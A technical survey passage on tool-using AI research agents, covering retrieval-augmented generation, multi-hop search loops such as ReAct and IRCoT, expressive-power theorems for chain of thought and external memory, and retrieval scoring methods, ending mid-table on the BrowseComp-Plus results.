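# Tool-using AI systems that reason over many information sources, and what they would need to count as generally intelligent

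## From single answers to multi-step research across sources

A tool-using AI system combines a language model with software that lets it look things up and act. It works through a task in many steps, such as searching the web, querying a company's database, opening a file or saving a note, and each result shapes the next step. OpenAI, Google and other companies sell such systems for research, data analysis and office work. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) presented one of them as a significant step toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth and level of ability. Whether that is right depends on how these systems work, where they fail and what counts as a step toward AGI.

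### What a language model does in a single turn

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the weights, until the network gives high probability to the words that come next in its training material. The weights then stay fixed while people use the model. The model takes in some text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), adds one token, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. In a single-turn task, the model receives one input and produces one answer, without looking anything up or taking any action in between.

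Under this arrangement, the model's knowledge stops at its training date, and much of what people ask about was never in the training material. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news. Further training on such material often doesn't solve the problem. It requires access to the weights, which the sellers of closed models do not provide; its cost grows with the amount of data; and it can damage abilities the model already had. Missing knowledge is also hard to notice, because a model that lacks a relevant fact often invents one in the same confident prose.

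A third limit is that many questions require intermediate results, and a model answering in a single turn has nothing to check them against. It can write out its reasoning before answering (a "chain of thought") and reread it, but the rereading relies on the same weights that produced any mistakes. Outside text helps reduce these mistakes. *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022) examined the reasoning of GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, on 40 questions from each of four test sets, and found that fetching new paragraphs between sentences of reasoning cut factual errors by up to half.

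### Repositories, tool calls, agents and harnesses

A repository is any store of information outside the model that the model can query, such as the web, a document collection, a database, a file system, or notes saved earlier. The model queries a repository through a tool call, a structured request such as the name of a search function followed by a query. The model only writes text. Ordinary software reads the request, runs the search, and puts the result into the context window as text.

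An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it chooses its next tool call based on the results so far. Tang and colleagues distinguish agents from pipelines by who decides the control flow. The designer of a pipeline fixes the order of steps in advance, including any loops, whereas an agent's model decides at run time whether to search, what to search for, and how often. A program that always searches three times is therefore a pipeline, even if its searches are elaborate.

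The harness is the software around the model that runs tool calls and decides what the model sees and remembers between steps. NVIDIA's *Add a Specialized Deep Research Skill to Agent Harnesses* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as examples, and lists managing sessions, chaining tools and executing code among their jobs. The same model can run in different harnesses, so a test score depends on both the model and the harness. When Google compared its own research agent with rival models in April 2026, it reported a lower score for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on a web-search test than the 84% Anthropic had reported. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* says such gaps probably arise because some testers run a model by itself and others run it inside its maker's own tooling.

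### A question that no single lookup can answer

MuSiQue, a test set of questions that need several facts, includes the question "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" Wu, Liang and Li (2026) use this question in *SAG2* to show why such questions are difficult. A system must find that Hort was born in Montebello, New York, before it can look for the passage that places Montebello in Rockland County. That passage doesn't mention Hort and shares few words with the question, which gives no reason to search for Montebello.

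This is a multi-hop question, meaning that it needs several facts, and one of them must be found before the next can be looked up. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) call the linking item (here Montebello) a bridge entity in *HotpotQA*, their dataset of about 113,000 questions written from Wikipedia articles. The dataset also contains questions whose two facts can be looked up at the same time, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams. When Yang and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions by hand, 42% were chains through a bridge entity. An average score on HotpotQA therefore combines results on questions that require step-by-step search with results on questions that only require more than one document.

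### Retrieval-augmented generation

The standard remedy for missing knowledge is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG: fetch relevant text, place it in front of the model, and let the model answer with the text at hand. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced the term. Their repository was Wikipedia as of December 2018, cut into 21 million passages of about 100 words each. One component, the retriever, turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers (vectors) and scores each passage by how well its vector lines up with the question's. A second component, the generator, is a language model that reads the question together with a retrieved passage and writes an answer. In the simpler of the two versions that Lewis and colleagues built, the two fit together like this:

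p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z), summed over the top-ranked passages z

Here x is the question, y a possible answer and z a passage. The first factor, p(z | x), is the weight the retriever assigns to a passage given the question. The second, p(y | x, z), is the probability the generator assigns to the answer given the question and that passage. Multiplying the two for each passage and adding up the products gives the probability of the answer. For example, if the retriever assigns weights of 0.7 and 0.3 to two passages, and the generator assigns the answer "Rockland County" a probability of 0.9 with the first passage and 0.2 with the second, the total is 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. The sum is an approximation because, at least in training, it includes only the five or ten best passages out of millions.

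The method worked well on questions with one-step answers. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, RAG gave exactly the right answer 44.5% of the time. T5, answering from memory alone, scored 34.5%, even though it had 11 billion weights and RAG's generator had only 400 million. Lewis and colleagues also showed that replacing the repository with a different version updates what the system can answer, with no retraining. Most current systems have dropped the weighted sum. Instead, as Tang and colleagues describe, they paste the retrieved passages into the model's input one after another. Basic RAG still retrieves once and then answers once.

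The formula shows why the system fails on the Erik Hort question. The retriever's weight for each passage, p(z | x), is based only on the question, so the passage about Montebello gets a low score, and a passage outside the top ten contributes nothing. A second problem in the 2020 version is that each term of the sum is based on a single passage, so no term includes both Hort's birthplace and Montebello's county. Putting all the passages into one input fixes the second problem but not the first. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of agents that retrieve, add that the model in such a pipeline cannot pause its answer to retrieve missing information, and tends to make something up instead.

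### How much a second lookup helps

Wu and colleagues, who work at a company that develops retrieval software, measured the effect on 1,000 MuSiQue questions. A single keyword search put every needed passage in the top ten for 17.5% of the questions. An agent that could run the same kind of search up to three times and then choose ten passages found them all for 63.9%. In a separate run with no new search, a scoring model reordered the first 100 hits, which raised the figure from 17.5% to 36.0%. The agent used a different model, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better selection accounts for a good part of the improvement and that a larger part depends on passages the first query missed.

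Khot and colleagues had found the same pattern with much older models. With GPT-3, retrieving after each sentence of reasoning raised the share of needed paragraphs found by 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the test set. A model with 3 billion weights that used this method even gave better answers than GPT-3, which is 58 times its size, gave with a single retrieval. On one of the four test sets, however, GPT-3's answers did not improve even though retrieval improved by 21 points, probably because the relevant facts were already in its weights.

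More recent studies also find that repeated retrieval helps, but they differ on how much. *Dissecting Agentic RAG* (2026) tested a small agent on 5,000 HotpotQA questions, removing its parts one by one. Limiting the agent to one retrieval step lowered the share of exact answers by 7.1 percentage points, more than any other single change. In *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026), the agent did clearly better than a fixed pipeline on the 18 of 120 questions for which the needed document arrived only after the first round of retrieval. But the freedom to keep searching also introduced a new kind of error, because it sometimes led the agent to evidence that was plausible but wrong. The benefit of repeated retrieval therefore depends heavily on how many questions require one lookup to inform the next. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question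 Answering* (2026) treats the procedure itself (when to search, what to ask next, what to keep, when to stop) as often the main influence on both accuracy and the kinds of error that occur.

### From RAG to research agents

The change from pipelines to agents took about five years. In 2021, OpenAI's WebGPT gave GPT-3 a text-only browser so it could search and collect evidence before answering. In 2022, MRKL used a language model to route requests to specialised modules, and ReAct had the model alternate between written reasoning and actions such as a search. In 2023, Toolformer trained a model to decide which tools to call and when. Mishra and colleagues trace today's retrieval agents back to these systems.

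OpenAI launched Deep Research in ChatGPT in February 2025. It ran on a version of the o3 model trained with reinforcement learning on difficult browsing tasks, and it worked for 5 to 30 minutes before returning a report with citations. It scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions across many subjects, where OpenAI's earlier o1 model had scored 9.1%. Tools may not account for all of the gain, because the underlying model had also changed. OpenAI also listed faults that more searching would not obviously fix. The system might have trouble telling authoritative information from rumour, and it often failed to convey how uncertain it was.

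At launch, Deep Research could read the open web and files that users uploaded. Its access to private repositories widened later, and an update in February 2026 let users connect it to any app and restrict searches to chosen sites. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* cautioned that web search reduces errors but does not eliminate them, and that longer reports are more likely to contain mistakes. In April, Google released two research agents that, according to Google's *Deep Research Max*, combine the open web with a customer's proprietary data; developers can also turn off web access. In July, OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) announced ChatGPT Work, an agent that gathers information across a user's apps and files and can work on a project for hours. In September, OpenAI added a Data agent that draws on Slack messages, dashboards,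 data warehouses and stored files. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, pointed out that OpenAI published no test results for it, in the same week that its rival Databricks released a benchmark. Such announcements establish what the products connect to but are poor evidence of how well they reason over what they find.

### Three readings of "stepping stone"

OpenAI called Deep Research a step toward AGI because it sees synthesising knowledge as a prerequisite for creating new knowledge, and it has long pictured AGI as able to produce new science. Definitions of AGI differ, but even if one accepts OpenAI's picture, the argument is incomplete. A system that meets one prerequisite may lack others, and a general system might meet the same prerequisite in a different way. How much is missing depends on which of three claims one has in mind.

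The most modest claim is that these systems do more tasks than a bare model. The right evidence is a comparison of the same model on the same questions, with and without lookup. Khot and colleagues made such comparisons, but the Humanity's Last Exam figures for Deep Research do not come from one. The claim holds for multi-hop questions, but it is still unclear how far, and how reliably, it extends to long and messy work.

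A bolder claim is that the parts of these systems, such as retrieval, tool calls, saved notes and the harness, will also be parts of a general system. Test scores are only indirect evidence about this, because a part may raise scores by making up for a weakness in current models and become useless once the weakness is gone. GPT-3, for example, gained nothing from better retrieval on the one test set whose facts it probably already had. The useful evidence is which parts still help as models improve. Training on public text cannot put a client's private files or tomorrow's news into the weights, so some form of lookup seems hard to do without. The case for any particular way of planning searches or keeping notes is much weaker. It is also debatable whether an ability that sits partly outside the model should count as the system's own.

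The boldest claim is that better search, longer runs and fewer errors would be enough to turn these systems into AGI. High scores alone cannot establish this, because a test covers only the tasks its makers thought to include. The claim also depends on whether the remaining failures shrink as the systems improve, and whether general intelligence requires something that lookup does not supply. The obvious candidate is lasting learning from experience. If these improvements failed to produce even one required ability, this claim would be false, but the two more modest claims could still be true.

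## How a model alternates between reasoning and lookup

An agent answers a multi-hop question by repeatedly working out what information is missing, looking it up, reading the result, and deciding what to do next. Researchers settled on this design in 2022, and some search agents still use it almost unchanged.

### The loop on a three-hop question

Written as an algorithm, the procedure is:

1. Put the question into the context window.
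2. Reason: write a sentence or more about what the context establishes and what is still missing.
3. If nothing is missing, or the run has reached its step limit, write the answer and stop.
4. Otherwise, write a tool call.
5. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the context window.
6. Go back to step 2.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this alternation formally. At step t the agent has a context c_t = (o₁, a₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_t), where each a is an action and each o is an observation, such as a search result. It chooses its next action with probability π(a_t | c_t). In earlier agents the possible actions were only tool calls. *ReAct* also lets the agent produce any piece of text as an action, called a "thought". A thought has no effect on the outside world and returns no observation, but it is added to the context from which the model computes its next tool call,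 so a useful thought can lead to a better call.

One question from the MuSiQue test set, which Khot and colleagues use as an example, asks for the castle in the city where the performer of the album *A Collection 1984–1989* was born. An agent might handle it like this:

| Round | Query | Fact in the result | What the next step takes from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | performer of *A Collection 1984–1989* | Jane Siberry performed it | the name "Jane Siberry" |
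| 2 | Jane Siberry birthplace | Siberry was born in Toronto | the name "Toronto" |
| 3 | castle in Toronto | the castle is Casa Loma | the answer |

Each query after the first contains a name from the result before it. When GPT-3 answered from memory, it attributed the album to the band The The, gave London as the band's birthplace, and answered "the Tower of London". Its first step was false, but the later steps followed sensibly from it. Step 3 of the algorithm is also difficult, because the agent has to judge whether it has enough evidence to stop.

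### Step-by-step search, planning first and parallel queries

In the loop above, the model chooses one query at a time. *Towards Agentic RAG with Deep Reasoning*, a survey by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), describes alternative systems in which the model writes a complete retrieval plan before the first search. For the castle question, the plan would have three lines, with blanks in the second and third ("birthplace of [performer]") that the system fills in as results arrive. Planning the whole task helps an agent avoid searches that look promising on their own but don't help answer the question. A plan works badly when a result contradicts one of its assumptions, for example if the performer turns out to be a band whose members come from different cities.

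Parallel queries save time when the parts of a question don't depend on each other, as in HotpotQA's comparison of Michael Jordan and Kobe Bryant. They don't help with the castle question. *SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for harder questions. A question has sequential constraints if one of its conditions refers to something the agent must identify first, and parallel constraints if the agent can check each condition separately.

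Going step by step is the most flexible of the three approaches, but it is slow and can commit the agent to an early mistake. Khot and colleagues' version calls the model again for every sentence of reasoning. Li and colleagues also describe tree-shaped searches, which need even more model calls but follow several lines of reasoning at once, so that one wrong assumption does not decide the outcome. An agent can also combine the approaches by sketching a plan, sending its independent queries together, and revising the plan when the results come in.

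### The compositionality gap

A model can fail a multi-hop question even when it knows every fact involved. Press and colleagues, who introduced the Self-Ask method in 2022, named this failure the compositionality gap. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the gap as the proportion of examples in which a model gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but fails to get from x to g(f(x)) directly. For example, if x is a book, f(x) its author and g(f(x)) the author's birth year, the model can name the author and give the author's birth year, but gives a wrong year when asked when the book's author was born.

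Press and colleagues found the gap in GPT-3 models, using two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* also found it in newer models, including Llama 3 and OLMo 2, and on a wider range of tasks.

Self-Ask prompts the model to break a question into subquestions and sends each one to Google's search engine, which can supply facts missing from the model's weights. The model also writes down its intermediate answers, which can help even if its weights contain all the facts. A higher score therefore doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the lookup.

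### Where ReAct helped and where it trailed

Yao and colleagues separated the two effects. They gave PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion weights, six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for Fever, in which the model must judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. They left the weights unchanged. The model could open a Wikipedia page by name and read the first five sentences, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given string, or submit an answer. They kept this tool much weaker than a good search engine to force the model to reason its way to the right page. For the comparison methods, they deleted the thoughts, the tool calls or both from the same worked examples.

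| Method | HotpotQA, exact answers | Fever, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 28.7% | 57.1% |
| Chain of thought, no tools | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Majority vote over 21 chains of thought | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Tool calls without thoughts | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct (thoughts and tool calls) | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| ReAct first, then majority vote if it finds no answer | 35.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote first, then ReAct if the vote is split | 34.2% | 64.6% |

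Thoughts improved tool use on both tests. But on HotpotQA, ReAct did worse than chain of thought without tools, and slightly worse than answering directly. To find out why, Yao and colleagues read 200 runs, 100 from each of ReAct and chain of thought. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain of thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought. Often the model got stuck repeating the same thought and tool call. Another 23% of ReAct's failures came from searches that returned nothing useful.

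Lookup removed one kind of error and added others, which is why the combined methods scored highest. The HotpotQA result probably understates what lookup can do, because the search tool was so weak. It is still good evidence that adding tools to a model does not automatically make it more accurate.

Thoughts helped more in tasks that consist of acting. In ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves objects around a simulated house, the model solved 71% of 134 games with the best of six ReAct prompts and 45% with the best prompt without thoughts. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model bought a product that met every requirement 40% of the time with ReAct and 30.1% of the time without thoughts, compared with 59.6% for expert humans.

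*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the explanation for results like these. In its experiments, on ALFWorld and other tasks, the performance came from the close similarity between the worked examples and the test tasks, not from alternating thoughts and actions or from the content of the thoughts. Even replacing words with synonyms affected the results. These findings undermine ALFWorld as evidence that the loop makes models better planners. They have less bearing on multi-hop questions, where the loop helps mainly by retrieving text that the model did not have.

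### Using each sentence as the next query

Khot and colleagues' method, IRCoT, simplifies the loop by using the model's latest sentence of reasoning as the query. The system first uses the question to retrieve a few paragraphs. The model then writes one sentence of reasoning, and the system discards anything after it. The system runs a keyword search with that sentence and adds the new paragraphs to the collection. These steps repeat until a sentence contains "answer is" or eight steps have passed. Finally, the model rereads the collection, capped at 15 paragraphs, and answers from scratch, which worked better than taking the answer from its earlier reasoning.

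IRCoT also improved the answers, besides finding more of the needed paragraphs. Khot and colleagues scored answers to 500 questions from each test set by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. With IRCoT, GPT-3 scored 7.1 points higher on HotpotQA than with a single retrieval, 13.2 higher on 2WikiMultihopQA and 7.1 higher on MuSiQue. IRCoT gave the exact answer to 57.7% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions, compared with a published 40.1% for Self-Ask, and to 34.2% of two-hop MuSiQue questions, compared with 15.2%. But the two systems used different models and repositories, so these gaps do not measure the methods alone.

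The comparison with a single retrieval is more informative because the model and the search engine stayed the same. With a very small model of 0.2 billion weights, the loop still found more of the right paragraphs, but the answers did not improve, because having the evidence in the context window is of little use to a model that cannot read it well.

### How newer agents search

The systems of 2022 stopped after seven or eight steps. Newer agents can run for a hundred, and their records are too long to judge by eye. Sang and colleagues made graphs of 1,350 such records, covering five agents and 270 questions. Each query is a point, and an arrow connects it to any later query that used something from its results. A language model draws most of the arrows. On 100 runs that people had also labelled, it scored 86% on a measure that penalises both missing and spurious arrows.

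Graph size varied widely between agents. On BrowseComp, a test of facts that are hard to find on the web, the median graph for the agent MiroThinker had 103 points, and its longest chains of dependent queries were about 26 steps long. More searching did not always lead to more correct answers. Another agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, had a median of 67 points on BrowseComp with its own model and 21 when the same harness ran OpenAI's GPT-5, yet the two versions answered 57.4% and 58.1% of the questions correctly across all three tests in the study. With its own model, Tongyi DeepResearch drew on several earlier results in 39% of its BrowseComp queries, so its searches did not form simple chains.

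Sang and colleagues then scored each run on three features: whether the evidence had the structure the question required (a chain for sequential constraints, direct support for parallel ones), whether the evidence behind the answer incorporated the question's conditions, and whether the agent had filled gaps from memory without checking. Given one correct and one incorrect run by the same agent, the combined score ranked the correct one higher about 85% of the time.

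On BrowseComp, an agent was more likely to answer correctly when the question's conditions appeared on the main path to its answer. This measure ranked correct runs above incorrect ones 76% of the time, while checking whether the agent had searched for each condition somewhere in its run did no better than chance. An agent can look up a condition and then fail to use it. In one run, an agent decided without evidence that the clues pointed to Bruno Mars and the duo Silk Sonic, and kept collecting facts about them after finding results that contradicted the question.

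These are correlations, and hard questions may cause both untidy searches and wrong answers. Four of the five agents ran on open models from 2025 with 30 to 32 billion parameters, so their error rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of late 2026.

### What intermediate steps add in principle

There is also a mathematical reason to expect the loop to help. Most current language models are transformers, networks that produce each token by passing text through a fixed number of layers. A transformer that has to answer immediately can therefore carry out only a fixed number of steps in sequence, however long the problem is. If it writes other tokens before answering, each one gives it another pass through the layers, and the earlier tokens record its progress.

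Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much this adds. For an input of n tokens, the power of a transformer depends on how many intermediate tokens it may write:

| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class for which circuits of fixed depth are enough |
| About log n | Only problems in L, which a computer can solve with about log n of working memory |
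| About n | Every problem that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve, and some harder ones at most up to the "context-sensitive" languages |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The results follow from a more general relation, which leaves out logarithmic factors on the right:

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n)) ⊆ TIME(t(n)² + n²)

CoT(t(n)) is the set of problems that some transformer can solve with t(n) intermediate tokens. TIME(t(n)) is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The left side holds because a transformer can imitate one step of the machine with each token it writes. The right side limits which problems the extra tokens let a transformer solve.

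One problem in the proof, directed graph connectivity, resembles multi-hop search. The task is to decide whether a series of one-way links leads from one point to another. Under standard conjectures, a transformer cannot solve this in general if it answers immediately or after about log n tokens, but about n² tokens are enough. The theorem applies to chains that can grow without limit, so it does not rule out answering a three-hop question in one pass. The compositionality gap is therefore a finding about trained models and does not follow from the theorem.

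The proofs assume that the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. The positive results also require small changes to the standard transformer design and an idealised form of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier tokens. The upper limits hold with or without these changes. The claim that a linear number of steps adds power assumes that TC⁰ is smaller than the class NC¹, and the limits on logarithmic steps assume that L is smaller than both P and the class NL. Nobody has proved these separations, and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey from August, still describes the classes beyond TC⁰ as "believed to be" more powerful. The exact match between polynomial steps and P does not depend on any of these conjectures.

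### A fixed model with an external memory

A model that reads a limited amount of text at a time and always gives the same output for the same input is equivalent to a machine with a fixed number of states. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) showed that adding an external memory removes this limit without changing the model's weights.

In the construction, one memory entry holds the next prompt. Simple software fetches the prompt, inserts the symbol stored at the current memory position, and passes the result to the model. The model then outputs the symbol to write, the direction to move and the prompt to use next. Fifteen prompts reproduce the fifteen states of a small universal Turing machine, which can carry out any computation if its memory starts with the right contents. Only 29 combinations of state and symbol need checking. Schuurmans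 ran them all on Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B, and the model got every one right.

The proof assumes unlimited memory and a model that always picks its most probable next token, so that each of the 29 outputs is repeatable. Schuurmans also kept the surrounding software too simple to be universal by itself. Even so, the result is only weak evidence about intelligence, because the model acts as a table with 29 rows, which a short program could replace. A system can be universal in this sense and still be unable to work out which computation a problem requires.

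Later work showed that the extra power comes from unlimited space to write and reread, which a finite lookup tool does not provide. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) proved that a language model with no external memory is also universal, provided it can go on writing indefinitely. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studied networks that carry a fixed number of bits from step to step, and showed that a tool with a finite memory and a limited set of commands adds almost nothing to what they can compute. If the tool's memory has 1,024 possible states, for instance, a network can do the same work internally with about 10 extra bits plus a constant. A single unlimited tape, by contrast, makes the network universal.

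### Facts in the weights and facts behind a tool

Lookup has a separate advantage, which is storage. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, compared models that memorise facts with models that query a database. Each fact consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". For a model that memorises, they proved that

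P ≥ (N / b) · Σ log₂ V_a, summed over the attributes a

where P is the number of weights, b the number of bits each weight can hold, N the number of names and V_a the number of possible values of attribute a. The proof is a counting argument. P weights of b bits have at most 2^(bP) possible settings, and each setting produces one complete set of answers. If the model type is to be able to learn any possible set of facts, it needs at least as many settings as there are sets.

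Houliston and colleagues ran an experiment with invented people, each assigned one of 7 possible birthplaces, 16,800 birth dates, 213 addresses and 100 occupations. That comes to about 31 bits per person, or 7.8 per fact. They cite evidence that language models store about 2 bits per weight in practice, which implies a minimum of about 3.9 weights per fact. The small transformers they trained needed about 8.1 weights per fact to recall 95% of the facts.

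A second theorem shows that a transformer with at most eight layers can answer every such question by querying a database. Its number of weights depends on the number of attributes but not on the number of people. The transformer only has to recognise the attribute, copy the name into a query, and copy the returned value into its answer. *T1* (2025) similarly proves that a model with a suitable tool can check whether a + b = c without storing any information about its training examples.

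Both of Houliston and colleagues' theorems make simplifying assumptions. The lower bound treats facts as arbitrary, whereas real facts are often related. In a talk on the same work, *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, Odonnat (2026) reported that related facts took fewer weights to memorise. The result on tools assumes questions in a fixed format and a database that returns the right value for every well-formed query. Web search does not guarantee correct results. The theorem also covers only a single lookup, so it does not show that a model can make several in sequence.

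### What a system could compute and what it learns to do

Most of these results are limited because they show only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. Houliston and colleagues say that their definition of what a model can learn leaves out the difficulty of training. Schuurmans worked with an already trained model, but several other models failed the test, and even the successful one could not reliably follow an instruction of the form "if this, do A, otherwise do B", so Schuurmans had to rewrite the prompts to avoid such instructions.

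Experiments suggest that models can learn to use the loop, but only if their training data contains enough facts. Houliston and colleagues trained small transformers to query a database. With fewer than about 1,000 facts in the training data, the models memorised the contents and did badly on a new database. Above that number, they learned a general way of writing queries that worked on databases they had never seen, and adding more facts no longer increased the number of weights they needed.

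Yao and colleagues saw a similar change in larger models. In PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion weights, prompting with ReAct examples gave the worst results of the four methods they compared. After further training on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct gave the best results, and the smaller model outperformed the larger one prompted with any of the four methods.

Sang and colleagues' comparison supports the same conclusion for current agents. They ran the Tongyi harness with Qwen3-32B, a model about the same size as Tongyi's own but with much less training in search, and kept the tools and search procedure the same. Qwen3-32B's median graph on BrowseComp had 6 points, compared with 67 for Tongyi's model, and its accuracy over the three tests was 17.8%, compared with 57.4%. The two models differ in other ways, so search training may not explain the whole gap, but access to the loop was clearly not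 enough.

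## Finding the right passage in a text collection

Most lookups in the agent's loop go through a search engine, called a retriever. If the retriever misses the passage the agent needs, the agent has to try another query or answer without it.

### The steps of one retrieval

A typical text retriever works in five steps:

1. Splitting: software cuts each document into passages. Short passages are easier to match precisely, but they can lose context, such as which company a table describes.
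2. Indexing: before any query arrives, the software records which words each passage contains, or converts each passage into a vector.
3. Scoring: the retriever compares the query with the index and keeps the best-scoring passages, often 100 or so.
4. Reranking: a slower model reads the query together with each of these passages and puts them in a new order. Some systems skip this step.
5. Reading: the harness places the top few passages in the context window, and the language model reads them.

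A reranker is more accurate than the first scoring step, but it has to process each passage again for every query, which would take far too long for a whole collection. It also cannot recover a passage that the first step left out, so the first scoring method limits the results of every later step. There are two main kinds of first scoring method.

### Keyword scoring

The standard keyword method is BM25, which grew out of work by Stephen Robertson, Karen Spärck Jones and others in the 1970s and 1980s. A passage earns points for each query word it contains. Rare words earn more than common ones, repeating a word earns more but with diminishing returns, and long passages earn less because they contain more words by chance. In symbols:

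score = Σ IDF(w) · f · (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ · (1 − b + b · length / average length)), summed over the query words w

Here f is how often the word occurs in the passage, and IDF(w) measures the word's rarity. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the usual version of IDF is about 9.2 for a word found in ten of them and 0.7 for a word found in half. The setting b controls the penalty for length, and k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word add less to the score. With k₁ = 0.9, a common default, ten occurrences in a passage of average length add only 1.7 times as much as one.

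BM25 is fast and good with names and unusual terms. But it only matches words, so a query about glasses misses a passage about spectacles.

### Embedding search

Embedding search can match the two. It compares texts as vectors, as the retriever in the original RAG system did. A neural network produces the vectors, usually of several hundred to a few thousand numbers each, and training pushes those of matching queries and passages to point in similar directions. The retriever compares directions by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

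cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| · |p|)

The cosine is 1 when the query vector q and the passage vector p point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the network can compute all the passage vectors in advance, a new query needs only one pass through the network and a search for the nearest vectors. But a single vector has to represent everything in the passage, so exact details can get lost.

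### Combining two rankings

Many systems run both searches and merge the results. BM25 scores and cosines are on different scales, so adding them directly makes little sense. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Buettcher introduced in 2009, uses only the positions. Each passage gets 1 / (60 + rank) from each list, and the system adds the two values. For example:

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Combined score |
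|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 1/61 + 1/69 = 0.0309 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 1/63 + 1/62 = 0.0320 |
| C | 12 | 1 | 1/72 + 1/61 = 0.0303 |

Passage B ranks first in the combined list, although neither search ranked it first. The constant 60 gives a lot of weight to agreement between the lists. A passage in fiftieth place on both scores 0.0182, which is higher than the 0.0164 for a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other. Fusion can therefore give a low rank to a passage that only one of the methods finds.

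### The limit on what vectors can represent

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that vectors of a given size cannot represent every combination of relevant documents. Take n documents and suppose that any k of them might be the right results for some query. Suppose also that the retriever must score each right document above each wrong one by a margin of at least 2γ, with all vectors of length 1. If the vectors have d numbers each, then

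C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. The proof is geometric. Two query vectors that retrieve different sets must be at least 2γ apart, so balls of radius γ around all the query vectors do not overlap. All these balls fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ, and comparing volumes gives the maximum number of them.

For a million documents and a margin of 0.2, the theorem requires vectors of at least 12 numbers to represent every pair of documents, 52 for every set of ten, 425 for every set of 100 and 3,296 for every set of 1,000. Web-scale systems usually use fewer than 1,000 numbers, and the largest research models use about 4,096, so the theorem alone rules out only large result sets. In practice the requirement is higher. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the vectors directly to fit the right answers, with no language model involved, they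 needed more than 18 numbers to represent every pair among 100 documents, although the theorem requires only 4.

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT. Each of its 50,000 documents lists things that an invented person likes, and each of its 1,000 queries has the form "who likes X?" and two right documents. All the right documents come from a group of 46, and the queries cover nearly every pair in the group. The best embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100, while BM25 was almost perfect. Given only those 46 documents, all at once, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly. But when they replaced the liked items in this 46-document version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, to below that of most embedding models.

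LIMIT is weaker evidence for the theorem than it looks. Vectors of 12 numbers can solve the 46-document version when adjusted directly, yet models whose vectors have thousands of numbers fail it, so vector size cannot be the reason. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) cites two independent studies that reached the same conclusion and attributed the failure to training. It also reports that, on realistic tests, embedding models fall far short of what their vectors could represent.

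### Separating the search engine from the model

Testing on the live web makes it hard to measure how much the retriever matters to an agent, because the score depends on both the model and a commercial search engine whose contents keep changing. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a fixed collection of documents. The team took questions from OpenAI's BrowseComp and had OpenAI's o3 model search for web pages that supported each answer. Fourteen students then spent over 400 hours checking that the pages were sufficient. To add distracting documents, the team had GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler ones and collected Google's results for them. The final test has 830 questions and 100,195 documents.

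Each agent could search as often as it liked and saw the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. Only the retriever changed:

| Agent's model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B |
|---|---|---|
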